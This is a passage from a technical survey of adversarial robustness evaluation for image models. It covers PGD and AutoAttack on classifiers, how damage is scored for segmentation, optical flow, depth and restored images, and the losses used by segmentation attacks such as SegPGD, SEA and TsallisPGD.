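The test covered digits and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In each run the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

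The runs reached different peaks of the loss. Two final perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. The loss fell and then rose again along the straight line between them. So the ball seems to contain a great many separate peaks of similar height, and it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

This is the basis for Mądry's conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order adversary. If other gradient-based attacks can't find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does, a network that withstands PGD should withstand them too. Mądry and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an unlimited attacker could.

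They acknowledge the main limitation, which is that their experiments don't rule out much higher isolated peaks. Even 100,000 starting points are sparse in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They would probably have missed a peak that only one start in a million leads to.

Restarts lowered accuracy on the digits by a few points, which is compatible with the clustering. When a classifier is barely right about an attacked image, a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label. Restarts matter most for these borderline images, because 20 attempts are more likely than one to find that higher loss.

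The conjecture has held up fairly well on adversarially trained classifiers. The usual test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD with automatically adjusted step sizes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's paper at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% under PGD-20 in 2017, so years of work on better attacks lowered the measured accuracy by less than two points. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of low-compute adversarial training, the full AutoAttack suite found nothing that its two PGD variants had missed.

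For one small network on the leaderboard, we can compare the attack with a proof. Its designers trained it to be easy to verify and proved that it stays correct on 32.24% of the test images whatever the perturbation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the attack missed a harmful perturbation for at most 0.4% of the images. This is a favourable case for the attack, because a network that is easy to verify is probably also easy to attack well. The network is also a poor classifier, with 44.73% accuracy on clean images.

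Such proofs are infeasible for most networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, point out that complete verification is NP-complete for common network types, which rules it out at useful sizes. Without a proof, accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and PGD doesn't measure the gap between them.

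Some defences break the conjecture's premise through gradient masking, which means making the gradient uninformative. One network on RobustBench kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% after the testers added 30 restarts of a random search that uses no gradients.

### Why PGD became the standard

PGD already existed in 2017, but that year brought new evidence that training against it produced networks that other attacks couldn't easily break. Brau and colleagues write that a defence in this field usually works against known attacks when it is proposed, and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. Such attacks have weakened adversarial training with PGD very little. Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their models.

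The results show why a weaker attack would not be enough. The CIFAR-10 model was trained with 7-step PGD, using perturbations of up to 8 grey levels.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model, 2017 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step (FGSM) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Stopping at one step would have overstated the model's robustness by more than ten points. One-step attacks were even worse for training. At large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to recognise those perturbations, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

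PGD is also easy to reuse because it needs only a differentiable loss and a way to project onto the allowed set. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on the images given to two vision-language models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, and measured how much worse the models answered questions about those images. The same generality let researchers apply PGD to dense prediction, though Mądry's evidence about local maxima with similar loss values came only from classifiers.

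For classifiers, researchers now often use PGD for routine measurements and AutoAttack for the final score. The 2026 study of low-compute adversarial training ran PGD-10 after every pass through the data to choose which version of the network to keep, then ran AutoAttack on that version. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD for most of their measurements because it takes much less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies only about one point higher.

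### CIFAR-10 robustness today

The best results are now far above the 2017 figures. As of April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench at 8/255 was 73.71%, for a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images. It gets 93.68% of clean images right, only about one point less than the 94.78% of a standard network on the same leaderboard, though it is also much larger. The standard network gets no images right under attack.

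*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, lists a higher figure, 75.28%, as the best result. That figure comes from a version of Bartoldson's network with an added component that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. When testers adapted the attack to that component, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

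Most defended models are well behind the leader. The 98 that Bunzel counted on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard averaged 53.44% robust accuracy. Smaller networks are still improving, but slowly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised a mid-sized network from 67.31% to 67.86%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with the current approach. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record model needed.

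In one small study, people who saw attacked images that had fooled the study's best model often disagreed with the original labels too. The study estimated that people would also score only about 90% on the attacked test set, because the attack changes roughly one image in ten so much that its label no longer fits. At 32 by 32 pixels, a budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes enough to change the correct answer, and a model could get a perfect score only by agreeing with labels that are no longer right.

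## Deciding what counts as damage to a per-pixel prediction

A dense model's output can be wrong in many ways at once, so testers should choose a damage score before choosing an attack loss. PGD raises whatever loss it is given, so without a separate definition of damage, they can't tell whether a higher loss means a worse prediction.

### Wrong labels in segmentation

The simplest score for segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of the $N$ pixels whose predicted label $\hat y_i$ matches the true label $y_i$:

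$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pixels with } \hat y_i = y_i}{N}.$$

Large classes dominate this score. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) gives every class the same weight. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it, $FP_c$ the number it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN_c$ the number of true pixels it misses. With $K$ classes,

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \text{IoU}_c.$$

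The denominator includes every true pixel of the class, so a class's IoU can't exceed its accuracy.

Unlike pixel accuracy, mIoU can distinguish a missed pedestrian from a falsely detected one. Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. If an attack makes the model label all the pedestrian pixels as road, pixel accuracy is 90%, but the pedestrian's IoU is zero and mIoU falls to 45%. If the attack instead makes the model label 10 road pixels as pedestrian, pixel accuracy is again 90%, but mIoU is 69%.

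Mean accuracy and mIoU can also rank attacks differently. Agnihotri and colleagues compared CosPGD with SegPGD, an earlier attack made for segmentation, on an adversarially trained network. After 300 iterations at a budget of 12/255, CosPGD reduced mean accuracy further (to 34.6%, against 35.9% for SegPGD), but SegPGD reduced mIoU further (to 11.3%, against 12.7% for CosPGD).

### Motion errors and the KITTI rule

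The usual error for optical flow is the end-point error (EPE), the length of the difference between the predicted vector $\hat f_i$ and the true vector $f_i$. Its mean over the image is

$$\text{mean EPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i, \qquad e_i = \|\hat f_i - f_i\|_2.$$

For stereo disparity, which has only one component, $e_i$ is the absolute difference.

An outlier rate instead counts the pixels whose error exceeds a tolerance. The best-known version comes from the 2015 edition of KITTI. Menze and Geiger, in *Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles*, count an error only if it exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true value. KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* states the same rule in reverse, accepting a pixel if its error is below 3 pixels or below 5%. A pixel is therefore an outlier when

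$$e_i > \max(3,\; 0.05\,\|f_i\|_2).$$

The absolute limit applies to true motions of up to 60 pixels, and the relative limit applies to larger motions. At 200 pixels of motion, the relative limit allows an error of up to 10 pixels.

In the appendix of the CosPGD paper, Agnihotri and colleagues join the two conditions with a union sign, which makes a pixel an outlier if *either* holds, rather than both. Under that version, the tolerance is half a pixel instead of 3 at 10 pixels of true motion, and 3 pixels instead of 10 at 200 pixels. The sign may be a misprint, since they say their calculation follows earlier work on RAFT. The union version gives an equal or higher outlier rate, so anyone comparing rates across papers should check the code.

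Menze and Geiger chose the tolerance to match the errors in their ground truth, which they found was accurate to within 3 pixels for most of the image but worse near the edges, where motions can reach 500 pixels. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues (2026), in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models*, apply the KITTI rule to their own hand-marked points for a similar reason. They argue that mean EPE would suggest a level of detail that the ground truth lacks. Yet when other people re-marked 100 of the points, the new marks were on average only 0.58 pixels from the originals, so a 3-pixel tolerance is generous for that dataset.

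A generous tolerance can hide the effect of an attack. Shifting every prediction by 2.9 pixels could leave the outlier rate at zero. Annotation error doesn't affect a comparison between two predictions by the same model, so a tolerance of one pixel or less is easier to defend there.

### One hundred pixels

Consider two attacks on an image of 100 pixels, where the model was perfect before the attack. One attack causes an error of 400 pixels of motion at a single pixel and leaves the other 99 predictions unchanged. The other causes an error of 4 pixels of motion at every pixel. All the true motions are below 80 pixels, so an error of 4 pixels exceeds 5% of each.

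| Score | One error of 400 | 100 errors of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean EPE | 4 | 4 |
| KITTI outlier rate | 1% | 100% |
| Root-mean-square error | 40 | 4 |
| Median error | 0 | 4 |

The two attacks have the same mean endpoint error (EPE), but the evenly spread error is a hundred times worse by outlier rate, and the single large error is ten times worse by root-mean-square error. Whoever chooses the metric therefore decides which attack counts as worse, perhaps without considering which is worse for a car.

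Damage also depends on things that none of these scores measure, such as whether the wrong pixels are clustered together. A single badly wrong pixel is easy to filter out, but 1% of a KITTI image is about 4,700 pixels, enough for a block 48 pixels wide and 97 tall that could cover a pedestrian. The size of the true motion matters too. A uniform error of 4 pixels could reverse the apparent direction of an object that moves 3 pixels, but it matters much less for one that moves 70. If the true motions were all 100 pixels, the same error would give an outlier rate of zero.

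### Depth and restored images

Stereo models predict disparity, but a car needs distance. Distance is $z = fB/d$, where $d$ is the disparity, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $B$ is the gap between the cameras. If $fB = 400$, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an error of −4 pixels changes its predicted distance to 11.1 metres. An object 50 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels, and the same error changes its predicted distance to 100 metres. The EPE is 4 in both cases, and both pixels are KITTI outliers.

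Two common depth scores separate these cases. The absolute relative error divides each error by the true depth $z_i$:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{|\hat z_i - z_i|}{z_i}.$$

It is 0.11 for the nearer object and 1 for the farther one. Threshold accuracy is the share of pixels where the prediction is within a chosen factor of the truth, usually 1.25:

$$\max\!\left(\frac{\hat z_i}{z_i},\, \frac{z_i}{\hat z_i}\right) < 1.25.$$

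The nearer object passes and the farther one fails.

AbsRel can grow much larger for overestimates than for underestimates. For an object 50 metres away, a prediction of 5 metres scores 0.9 and a prediction of 500 metres scores 9. Underestimates can never score above 1, so a high average mostly reflects objects predicted too far away. Rescaling can also hide damage. Some monocular models predict depth only up to an unknown scale, so evaluators multiply each predicted depth map by a constant to match the ground truth before scoring it. If they refit that constant after the attack, an attack that doubles every depth appears to do nothing.

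For restored images, the usual scores are peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and structural similarity (SSIM), and higher is better for both. With colour values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{MSE}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference from the reference image. An error of 8/255 at every value gives 30.1 decibels, and each further 10 decibels means a tenfold smaller MSE.

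SSIM compares small patches and averages the results. For a restored patch $p$ and a reference patch $q$,

$$\text{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + c_1)(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants, usually $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$, prevent division by zero. Roughly, the left-hand factors compare brightness and the right-hand factors compare texture. Identical patches score 1.

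An attack can lower SSIM a great deal by adding faint patterns to smooth areas. Suppose the reference is a flat grey patch. A restoration that is 8 levels too bright throughout has an SSIM of 0.998, while one with a fine checkerboard of plus and minus 8 levels has an SSIM of 0.48, although the PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases. On a strongly textured patch, the same checkerboard would give an SSIM of about 0.99.

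SSIM also penalises noise more heavily than blur. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) built the *RobustSpring* benchmark by corrupting frames of rendered video. To make the corruptions look about equally strong, they let noise lower the SSIM of the input to 0.2 but stopped most other corruptions at about 0.7.

### Four kinds of damage

An attack on a per-pixel model can raise the average error, make the predictions at many pixels wrong, corrupt the predictions in a region that matters, or bring the output close to a false one chosen by the attacker. An attack that is good at one of these may be poor at another.

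The difference between average error and broken pixels appears in real models as well as in the 100-pixel example. Oei and colleagues measured how far flow networks' predictions moved under 20 corruptions, such as rain, blur and noise. The same scores apply to these corruptions, although they are not adversarial attacks.

| Network | Error on clean images (pixels) | Mean change under corruption (pixels) | Share of pixels that moved by more than 1 |
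|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 17.5% |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 40.9% |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 38.3% |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 20.2% |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 18.8% |

Neither FlowNet2 nor GMFlow is more robust on both measures. FlowNet2's mean change is more than twice GMFlow's, but its predictions changed by more than one pixel at fewer than half as many pixels. Rain and snow alone account for about three quarters of FlowNet2's total change.

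A compromise is to let each error count for more as it grows, but only up to a limit. Chung, Park and colleagues (2025) do this for depth in *ETA*, converting the mean squared error $\Delta$ in each patch to $1 - \exp(-\Delta/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the scale. The result never exceeds 1, so one patch with a very large error can't dominate an average. They use it to train a detector of unreliable depth, but it would also work as a damage score.

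Whole-image scores can hide damage to a small region. Menze and Geiger's method had flow outliers at 5.6% of background pixels and 22.2% of foreground pixels, which in KITTI are the pixels on moving vehicles. The overall rate was 8.4%, because the foreground makes up about a sixth of the scored pixels. An attack that doubled the foreground rate and left the background rate unchanged would raise the overall rate to only about 12%.

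Some regions don't count toward the score. KITTI's ground truth for moving objects comes from fitting rigid car models to laser scans, which doesn't work for people, so Menze and Geiger masked out pedestrians and cyclists. An attack could therefore erase a pedestrian's predicted motion without changing the KITTI flow score. To measure that damage, a tester needs a mask showing where the pedestrians are, and either another source of ground truth or the unattacked prediction for comparison.

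If the attacker wants a particular false output, the natural score is the distance to that output. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed printed patches that make a nearby surface seem to vanish into the distance. They score only the patch region, and count a pixel as a success if its error exceeds the KITTI tolerance *and* it appears at least a chosen number of times farther away than it is. Against STTR, a transformer-based stereo network, a simpler patch caused a large mean error of 45 pixels of disparity but was nearly useless for making an object disappear, since only 5% of pixels met this definition. Their full method caused a mean error of 69 pixels, and 92% of pixels met the definition.

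Final distances to different targets aren't directly comparable, because the original prediction is closer to some targets than to others. In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, the best attack on RAFT ended 3.5 pixels from a target of zero motion and 18.8 pixels from a target of reversed motion. The starting distances were about 32 and 65 pixels. The attack therefore removed 89% of the distance to the zero-motion target and 71% of the distance to the reversed one, a much smaller difference than the one between the final distances.

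An average distance can also hide pixels that the attack never reached. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore plot how many pixels end up within each distance of the target, which they can do without having to choose a tolerance.

### Ground truth or the clean prediction?

All of these scores need a reference. Comparing the attacked prediction with the ground truth gives the model's error under attack, while comparing it with the clean prediction, the model's output before the attack, gives the change that the attack caused.

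Suppose an object moves 10 pixels to the right. An inaccurate model predicts 2 pixels both before and after an attack, while a better model predicts 10 before and 13 after. The inaccurate model looks perfectly robust because its prediction doesn't change, but its error under attack is 8 pixels, compared with 3 for the better model. A model that gives the same output for every input would show zero change under any attack.

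Something like this happens with real networks. In Oei and colleagues' results, SPyNet's predictions change less under attack than RAFT's, but its error on clean images is almost three times as large. In the PCFA paper, SPyNet was also the least accurate of five flow networks and the most robust to attack.

The two references are connected by the triangle inequality. Let $C$ be the mean EPE on clean images, $D$ the mean change and $E$ the mean error under attack, all over the same pixels. Then

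$$|D - C| \;\le\; E \;\le\; D + C.$$

For RAFT, this puts the error on corrupted images between 4.2 and 7.1 pixels. For SPyNet, the error could be anywhere from 0.1 to 8.5 pixels, so these figures don't show which network is more accurate on corrupted images. Stability is a weaker guide to error when a model is less accurate to begin with.

The RoCo-Spring challenge, which uses Oei and colleagues' corruptions, scores entries partly by the upper limit, $D + C$. In *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow*, Chanda and Kumar (2026) report 4.74 pixels for their entry, the sum of a clean error of 1.41 and a change of 3.33. They note that this sum is a proxy, not a measured error. By the inequality, the true error could be as low as 1.9 pixels. Scoring by the sum does prevent a model that always gives the same output from winning on stability alone.

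Researchers who prefer the clean prediction want to keep accuracy and robustness separate. The PCFA paper argues that the two probably hinder each other, and Oei and colleagues say that an accurate model must respond to any change in its input. That second claim is too strong, because Oei and colleagues define optical flow as the true motion of visible surfaces, which image noise doesn't alter. A perfect model would predict the same correct flow with or without the noise. The evidence on whether real models face a trade-off is mixed. The more accurate networks were less robust to PCFA, but tended to be slightly more robust to Oei and colleagues' corruptions.

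The ground truth contains errors. In 2017, KITTI corrected its flow ground truth for moving objects, and the foreground outlier rate of Menze and Geiger's method fell from 22.2% to 18.9% without any change to the method. Comparing against the clean prediction avoids this problem and is possible for every image. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* does this wherever ground truth is missing. This is practical, but the reported "end-point error" then measures how inaccurate the prediction is on datasets with ground truth, and how much the attack changes the prediction on datasets without it.

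With ground truth, a tester can report the clean error, the error under attack and the change in the prediction, since all three come from the same two predictions. Without it, the tester can't compute the error under attack directly. The PCFA paper instead plots each network's clean accuracy, taken from the official KITTI and Sintel leaderboards, against the change in its prediction under attack.

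## Attacking per-pixel labels with cross-entropy and its replacements

An attack on segmentation aims to flip as many pixel labels as possible, but PGD can't maximise that count directly. A tiny change to the input usually flips no labels, so the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Testers therefore need a smooth attack loss, and the obvious choice is the training loss, cross-entropy, summed over the pixels.

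With that loss, PGD can stop making progress while many pixels are still classified correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 to attack DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The network's mIoU on clean images was about 76%. The table compares plain PGD with SegPGD, which changes only the loss.

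| Iterations | mIoU under PGD with cross-entropy | mIoU under SegPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.69% | 6.76% |
| 5 | 8.00% | 4.86% |
| 10 | 7.02% | 3.84% |
| 20 | 6.84% | 3.31% |
| 40 | 6.79% | 2.69% |
| 100 | 7.01% | 2.15% |

The last 90 iterations of PGD did not make the attack any stronger, and the accuracy averaged over classes also stayed at 24%. In the example images, PGD had made the model label most of the picture as a class that was present in the scene, so the region belonging to that class was still labelled correctly.

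*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from plain PGD on the same architecture, with mIoU falling from 4.36% after 10 iterations to 2.85% after 100. The mIoU at which the attack levels off evidently depends on the trained network or on details of the attack, but in both cases ten times as much computation lowered it only slightly.

### Why lost pixels pull hardest

Let $u_k$ be a pixel's score for class $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the softmax function computes from the scores. By the chain rule, the input gradient of the summed loss is

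$$\nabla_x \sum_i \ell_i = \sum_i \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\, \nabla_x u_{ik}.$$

The factor $\nabla_x u_{ik}$ depends on the network and measures how strongly the input affects a score. The other factor depends only on the loss and the current probabilities, so the tester can change it by choosing a different loss.

For cross-entropy, this second factor is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. Writing $p$ for the probability of the correct class and $K$ for the number of classes, Croce and colleagues show that

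$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u \ell\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p)^2 + (1-p).$$

Both bounds grow as $p$ falls toward zero, so a pixel's influence is greatest when the model is already completely wrong about it. The upper bound can be tightened to $2(1-p)^2$, because the squares of the other probabilities add up to at most the square of their sum. The norm is therefore between 1 and 1.41 times $1-p$.

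With two classes, the gradient norm is exactly $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. A pixel that is still correctly classified with $p = 0.9$ has a norm of 0.14. A pixel that the attack has already flipped, with $p = 0.01$, has a norm of 1.40 and therefore about ten times as much influence on the attack.

Under an L∞ budget, PGD keeps only the sign of the total gradient at each input value. This total is a weighted sum of contributions from the output pixels that the input value influences, and its sign determines which way the value moves. If those pixels are all equally sensitive to the input value, one misclassified pixel can outweigh nine correctly classified ones.

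This also means that the attack slows down as it succeeds. Suppose every correct pixel has $p = 0.9$ and every wrong one has $p = 0.01$. The wrong pixels account for about half of the total pull when they make up 10% of the image, and 91% of it when they make up half. Real probabilities are more varied, but when Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, the loss from wrong pixels also dominated the total.

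A classifier that makes one prediction per image doesn't have this problem. Its gradient is also small when the prediction is confident and correct, but no other predictions contribute to the gradient, so the sign update still takes a full step.

The problem is also specific to untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the same formula applies with $p$ as the probability of the target class. Pixels with low $p$ contribute most to the gradient, and their contribution shrinks as $p$ rises, which is what the tester wants.

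### SegPGD and the pixels that recover

Gu and colleagues split the sum into correct and wrong pixels and weight the two parts differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \ell_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ is the total number. The attack sorts the pixels into correct and wrong again at every iteration. In the first iteration $\lambda$ is zero, so only correct pixels count. Halfway through, a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one, and by the end the weights are almost equal.

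Keeping $\lambda$ at zero and ignoring wrong pixels throughout can undo some of the attack's progress. A newly flipped pixel is often only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If it no longer contributes to the loss, nothing keeps it there, and later steps that target other pixels may push it back, so the attack has to flip it again.

In *RP-PGD*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested which wrong pixels need this protection by attacking PSPNet on PASCAL VOC for 100 iterations with ordinary cross-entropy. Fewer than 1% of the pixels that the model misclassified on the clean image ever became correct during the attack, so the pixels that need protection are the ones that the attack itself flips.

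They then compared attacks that kept different groups of pixels in the loss. Attacking only pixels that had been correct at every iteration so far left an mIoU of 2.65%. Adding the pixels that the attack had flipped reduced this to 0.65%, and adding the pixels that were wrong from the start lowered it only slightly more, to 0.61%. On an adversarially trained version, the three attacks left mIoUs of 13.37%, 10.06% and 9.83%.

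This experiment probably exaggerates how much setting $\lambda$ to zero weakens the attack. Zhang's first attack permanently drops a pixel from the loss once it is misclassified, even if it is later classified correctly again. In SegPGD with $\lambda = 0$, such a pixel would rejoin the loss at the next iteration. But Gu and colleagues also found that ignoring misclassified pixels throughout, or fixing $\lambda$ at values such as 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, was less effective than their linear schedule. Logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well.

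A one-step attack can safely ignore pixels that are already misclassified, because there are no later steps in which they could become correctly classified again. On an undefended PSPNet, this change to FGSM lowered the mIoU from 36.8% to 30.8%.

SegPGD's correction is fairly weak for most of the attack. In the two-class example, the lost pixel starts with ten times the pull of the correct one. In a 100-iteration attack, SegPGD's weights no longer fully offset this after around the 20th iteration, and by the halfway point the lost pixel pulls about three times harder. This may be partly why SegPGD was still improving slowly after 100 iterations in the first table.

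The weights also depend only on whether the predicted label is correct. With two classes, a pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.51 gets a very different weight from one at 0.49, while pixels at 0.49 and 0.01 get the same weight. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that these jumps make the gradient's direction fluctuate, and their attack, CosPGD, uses a weight that changes smoothly.

### Bounded and masked losses

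Croce and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their first replacement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the model's probabilities at a pixel, $e_y$ the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct class, and $m$ the average of the two. Then

$$\ell_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m),$$

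where $D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_k a_k \log(a_k/b_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cross-entropy can grow without limit, but this loss never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Their derivation shows that the gradient with respect to the scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$\tfrac12\, p \,\log\frac{1+p}{p}.$$

This factor goes to zero as $p$ does, so a pixel has less influence as the model becomes more confidently wrong about it. In the two-class example, the correct pixel now has a gradient norm of 0.048, about 1.5 times the misclassified pixel's 0.032. This weighting doesn't require sorting the pixels into two groups.

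The same property would be harmful in training, where confidently wrong predictions most need correcting. Croce and colleagues tried their losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. A good attack loss therefore may not be a good training loss, even for the same model.

This loss could also weaken a targeted attack. If $y$ is the target class, the gradient vanishes at pixels where the target's probability is close to zero, which are the pixels furthest from the attacker's goal. But Croce and colleagues used this loss for their "grass" and "sky" attacks, so the problem is not always serious.

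Their second replacement, masked cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss at correct pixels and zero at wrong ones. It is the same as SegPGD with $\lambda$ fixed at zero, which Gu and colleagues had rejected because flipped pixels can become correct again. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the same danger, but in their tests of six models at three budgets each, masked cross-entropy gave the lowest pixel accuracy of any single attack in 11 of the 18 cases.

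One likely reason for the disagreement is the step size. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, which is large enough to push a barely misclassified pixel back across the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that shrinks its steps when progress stalls.

The budget matters too. The table shows results for UPerNet, a segmentation network that Croce and colleagues trained on perturbations of up to 4/255.

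| Loss | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% | 73.9% | 38.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 74.0% | 31.5% |

Croce and colleagues suggest an explanation. At a large budget, the attack can push flipped pixels so far past the boundary that they are unlikely to recover, so it can safely concentrate on the rest. At a small budget, many flipped pixels stay close to the boundary, and the loss must still include them to keep them misclassified. They call this a conjecture because they didn't measure how many pixels recovered at each budget.

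### Attacking mIoU

Testers usually compute mIoU from the pixel counts of the whole test set, so an attack on one image can't optimise it directly. Since a class's IoU can't exceed its accuracy, Croce and colleagues instead attack an upper bound:

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac1K\sum_{c}\frac{TP_c}{N_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of pixels of class $c$ in the test set. The right-hand side is a weighted count of correct pixels, in which each pixel of class $c$ has a weight of $1/N_c$. It splits into a separate sum for each image, so PGD can lower it one image at a time.

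The class-balanced version of masked cross-entropy multiplies each pixel's loss by $1/N_c$. If a dataset had nine times as many road pixels as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel. In practice, the weights come from the training images so that the attack doesn't use information about the test set.

The bound ignores false detections. In the earlier example of 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, an attack that makes the model label 10 road pixels as pedestrian reduces mIoU to 69%, but the bound falls only to 94%. Turning road into pedestrians therefore increases the balanced loss only slightly, although it lowers mIoU a lot.

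Even so, it gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of the 18 cases. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, it reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the unbalanced version. But it was less effective against pixel accuracy, which it reduced to 36.9%, compared with 31.5% for the unbalanced version. A tester who reports both scores from one attack will probably overstate at least one of them.

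### The SEA ensemble

No single loss was best everywhere, so Croce and colleagues combined the three into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). SEA attacks with each loss for 300 iterations and keeps the worst result.

Each run uses twice the permitted budget for the first 90 iterations, one and a half times the permitted budget for the next 90, and the permitted budget for the last 120. At each change, the attack projects its current perturbation onto the smaller ball and continues from there. Croce and colleagues added this schedule because their attacks sometimes got stuck, whichever loss they used. In nearly every comparison, it worked better than 300 iterations at the permitted budget or three restarts of 100 iterations.

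For pixel accuracy, SEA can pick the most damaging attack for each image separately. For mIoU, the effect of switching attacks on one image depends on the choices for all the others, and trying every combination is infeasible. SEA therefore starts with the single attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. After 5 to 10 passes, usually no switch lowers it further. A more damaging combination may still exist, so the reported worst case is only an upper limit on the worst mIoU.

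On the robust UPerNet at 8/255, SEA lowered accuracy to 71.7% and mIoU to 34.6%, compared with 73.9% and 38.4% for the best single loss. At 12/255, accuracy was 28.1% with SEA and 31.5% with the best single loss. SEA uses three times as many iterations as a single attack, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When Croce and colleagues increased each of the three runs from 300 to 500 iterations, the scores fell by only about 0.1 points. The different losses seem to be effective on different images.

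Croce and colleagues' comparison with older attacks changed the optimiser as well as the loss. They ran SegPGD with ordinary PGD and a fixed step size, but ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. Matyasko and colleagues later used the same setup for every loss. On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, SegPGD's result improved from 45.3% to 35.9% (lower is stronger), while masked cross-entropy stayed at 31.5%. About two thirds of masked cross-entropy's apparent advantage over SegPGD had therefore come from the optimiser.

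### Moving the focus during the attack

Matyasko and colleagues introduced TsallisPGD in 2026. It uses a family of losses with one adjustable parameter, $q$:

$$\ell_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at $q = 0$ it is $1-p$. For any $q$ below 1, the loss is bounded and its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. A lower $q$ makes a pixel's influence fall faster as the model becomes less confident in the correct class.

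A pixel's pull is therefore roughly proportional to $p^{1-q}(1-p)$. It is small when the model is certain of the right answer, small again when the pixel is lost, and greatest in between, at

$$p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

Matyasko and colleagues derive this peak from the lower bound on the gradient. Their value is exact for two classes and approximate for more. At $q = 0$ the peak is at a probability of 0.5. At $q = -2$ it is at 0.75, so the attack concentrates on pixels that are still correct by a fairly safe margin.

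The next table gives the two-class gradient norm for each of these losses. Only comparisons within a column matter, because PGD's sign update does not depend on the gradient's overall scale.

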